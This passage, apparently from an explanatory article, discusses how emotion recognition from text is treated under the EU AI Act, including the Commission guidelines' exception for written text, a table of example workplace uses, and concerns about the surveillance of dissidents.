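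Mohammad's examples also include software used to persecute dissidents by detecting people's attitudes to the authorities. Political surveillance of this kind doesn't depend on what people actually feel. If someone writes, "I am furious about how the ministry treated my mother," an official looking for critics needs only the attitude expressed in the post, whether the writer was really furious or mostly sad. The software can therefore expose dissidents even though the gap between felt and expressed emotion makes it unreliable for judging people's psychology.

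### The EU's ban and the exception for text

The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't ban emotion recognition in all settings, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. The European Commission published guidelines on this and other bans on 4 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025).

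The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions. They place written text outside it, as both Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* report. The law firm Freshfields adds that typing patterns count as biometric data. The results can look odd:

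| Use of AI | Does the ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their voices | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions through their voices | No |
| An employer infers applicants' emotions from their faces | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' emotions from how they type | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' emotions from the words they type | No |
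| An airline detects that a pilot is tired | No, because fatigue isn't an emotion |

An employer could therefore search staff messages for anger without breaking this ban, although data protection law might still forbid it. The ban also doesn't prevent a chatbot from checking what people write for signs of distress.

Mohammad's work partly supports treating text differently from facial expressions. There is little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal a person's inner state, while considerable research suggests that language reveals something about it. A text classifier is therefore less likely to be pseudoscience, but it is no less intrusive, since employees have more to fear from software that can tell who is unhappy with management.

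The exception for text is also less secure than the table suggests. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. According to StratNews Global's *EU unveils sweeping AI guidelines, says not legally binding*, a Commission official said that the guidelines are not legally binding. A court could therefore still decide that the ban covers an employer who reads emotions from staff emails.
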